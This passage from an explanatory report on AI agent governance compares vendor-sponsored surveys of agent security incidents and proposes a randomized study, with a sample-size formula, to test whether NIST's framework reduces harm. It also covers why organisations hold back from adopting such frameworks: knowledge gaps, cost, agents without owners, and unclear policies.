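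| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Business leaders | AI Index and McKinsey | An AI incident that caused harm | 8% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | An incident related to an agent | 65% |
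| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 senior technology staff in the US and UK | Gravitee | A security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |

The three highest figures come from surveys that sellers of agent security or management products paid for. The surveys also worded their questions differently. A "suspected" incident may turn out to be nothing, while the AI Index survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure. A company that answered one survey before adopting a framework and another afterwards might seem to improve a great deal only because the question had changed.

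Public incident records don't show whether the frameworks reduce harm. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but AI use also grew, so the increase doesn't show that frameworks failed. A useful framework might raise the number of recorded incidents at first. For example, a manufacturer that started comparing its bank records with its invoices every day would discover wrong payments that it used to miss.

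None of this evidence isolates the effect of a framework.

### A study that could find out

A convincing study would decide at random which companies receive help first. Suppose a vendor has 1,100 customers that use the same payables agent. A random half get immediate help applying NIST's framework and building the matching controls, and the other half get the same help a year later. If companies chose for themselves, the careful ones would probably volunteer first, and they might lose less money even without a framework.

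Accountants who don't know which group a company belongs to would compare its payments with its invoices and count the harmful errors. They would check both groups the same way from the first day, so that a group could not appear to have more incidents just because its monitoring was better.

The number of companies has to be large because serious incidents are uncommon. If *p*₁ is the share of companies with an incident in a year without help and *p*₂ the share with help, each group needs about

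*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

companies. The constants give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If help halves the rate from 8%, as in the AI Index survey, to 4%, *n* is about 550. Researchers could manage with fewer companies if they also sent each one a set of planted false invoices, with its consent, because every company would then produce many results. But that would only test resistance to attacks.

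A third group could receive the controls without the framework. If it did as well as the group that received both, the extra governance work would have had no measurable benefit that year. It might still help later, when the vendor changes the model and someone has to remember to repeat the tests.

A cheaper study could use events that force companies to adopt a framework. For example, an insurer might start requiring one from some of its customers on a fixed date. Researchers could compare those customers' claims before and after that date with the claims of similar companies that faced no such requirement.

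### Why organisations hold back

Lack of knowledge seems to be a bigger obstacle to responsible AI measures than lack of money. In the AI Index survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, up from 51% a year earlier, while 48% named resource or budget constraints. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives, but the respondents were business leaders and may have been reluctant to blame themselves.

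Cost is probably a heavier burden for small companies. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $100 million, a $1 million programme would take 1%. Only ACT, an association of app developers, directly warned in its filing to NIST that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could shut out small developers.

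There is less direct evidence for the complaint that there are too many documents. Organisations in the AI Index survey that reported any regulatory influence named an average of about 2.4 sources, so many have to reconcile several texts. The filers' preference for extending existing frameworks suggests that they don't want another one. Neither finding shows that companies gave up because they had too much to read.

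Surveys suggest that organisations are more likely to have assigned responsibility for AI governance as a whole than for individual agents. Only 5% of organisations in the AI Index survey had no department with primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9% in 2024. But the Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the survey Zenity sponsored, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. A company can have a head of AI governance and still have nobody responsible for the agent that handles its payables. It may not even know about all its agents, since 82% of organisations in the survey for Token Security had found some they hadn't known about.

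Rules can also fail to reach the people they apply to. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 65% of executives considered their organisation's AI policies "very clear", while 57% of knowledge workers called theirs unclear, hard to find or non-existent. The figures probably come from Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), for which Okta commissioned a survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers.

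Agents change faster than the guidance. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 24 were released or received major updates to their agentic features in 2024 and 2025. NIST's framework predates that period, and NIST has not yet published its control overlays for agents. In Dynatrace's survey, 45% of leaders had difficulty defining when an agent needs a person's approval. More specific guidance could help with that. Slow guidance is a weaker excuse for leaving agents without owners, since a company can name an owner without waiting for a new edition.
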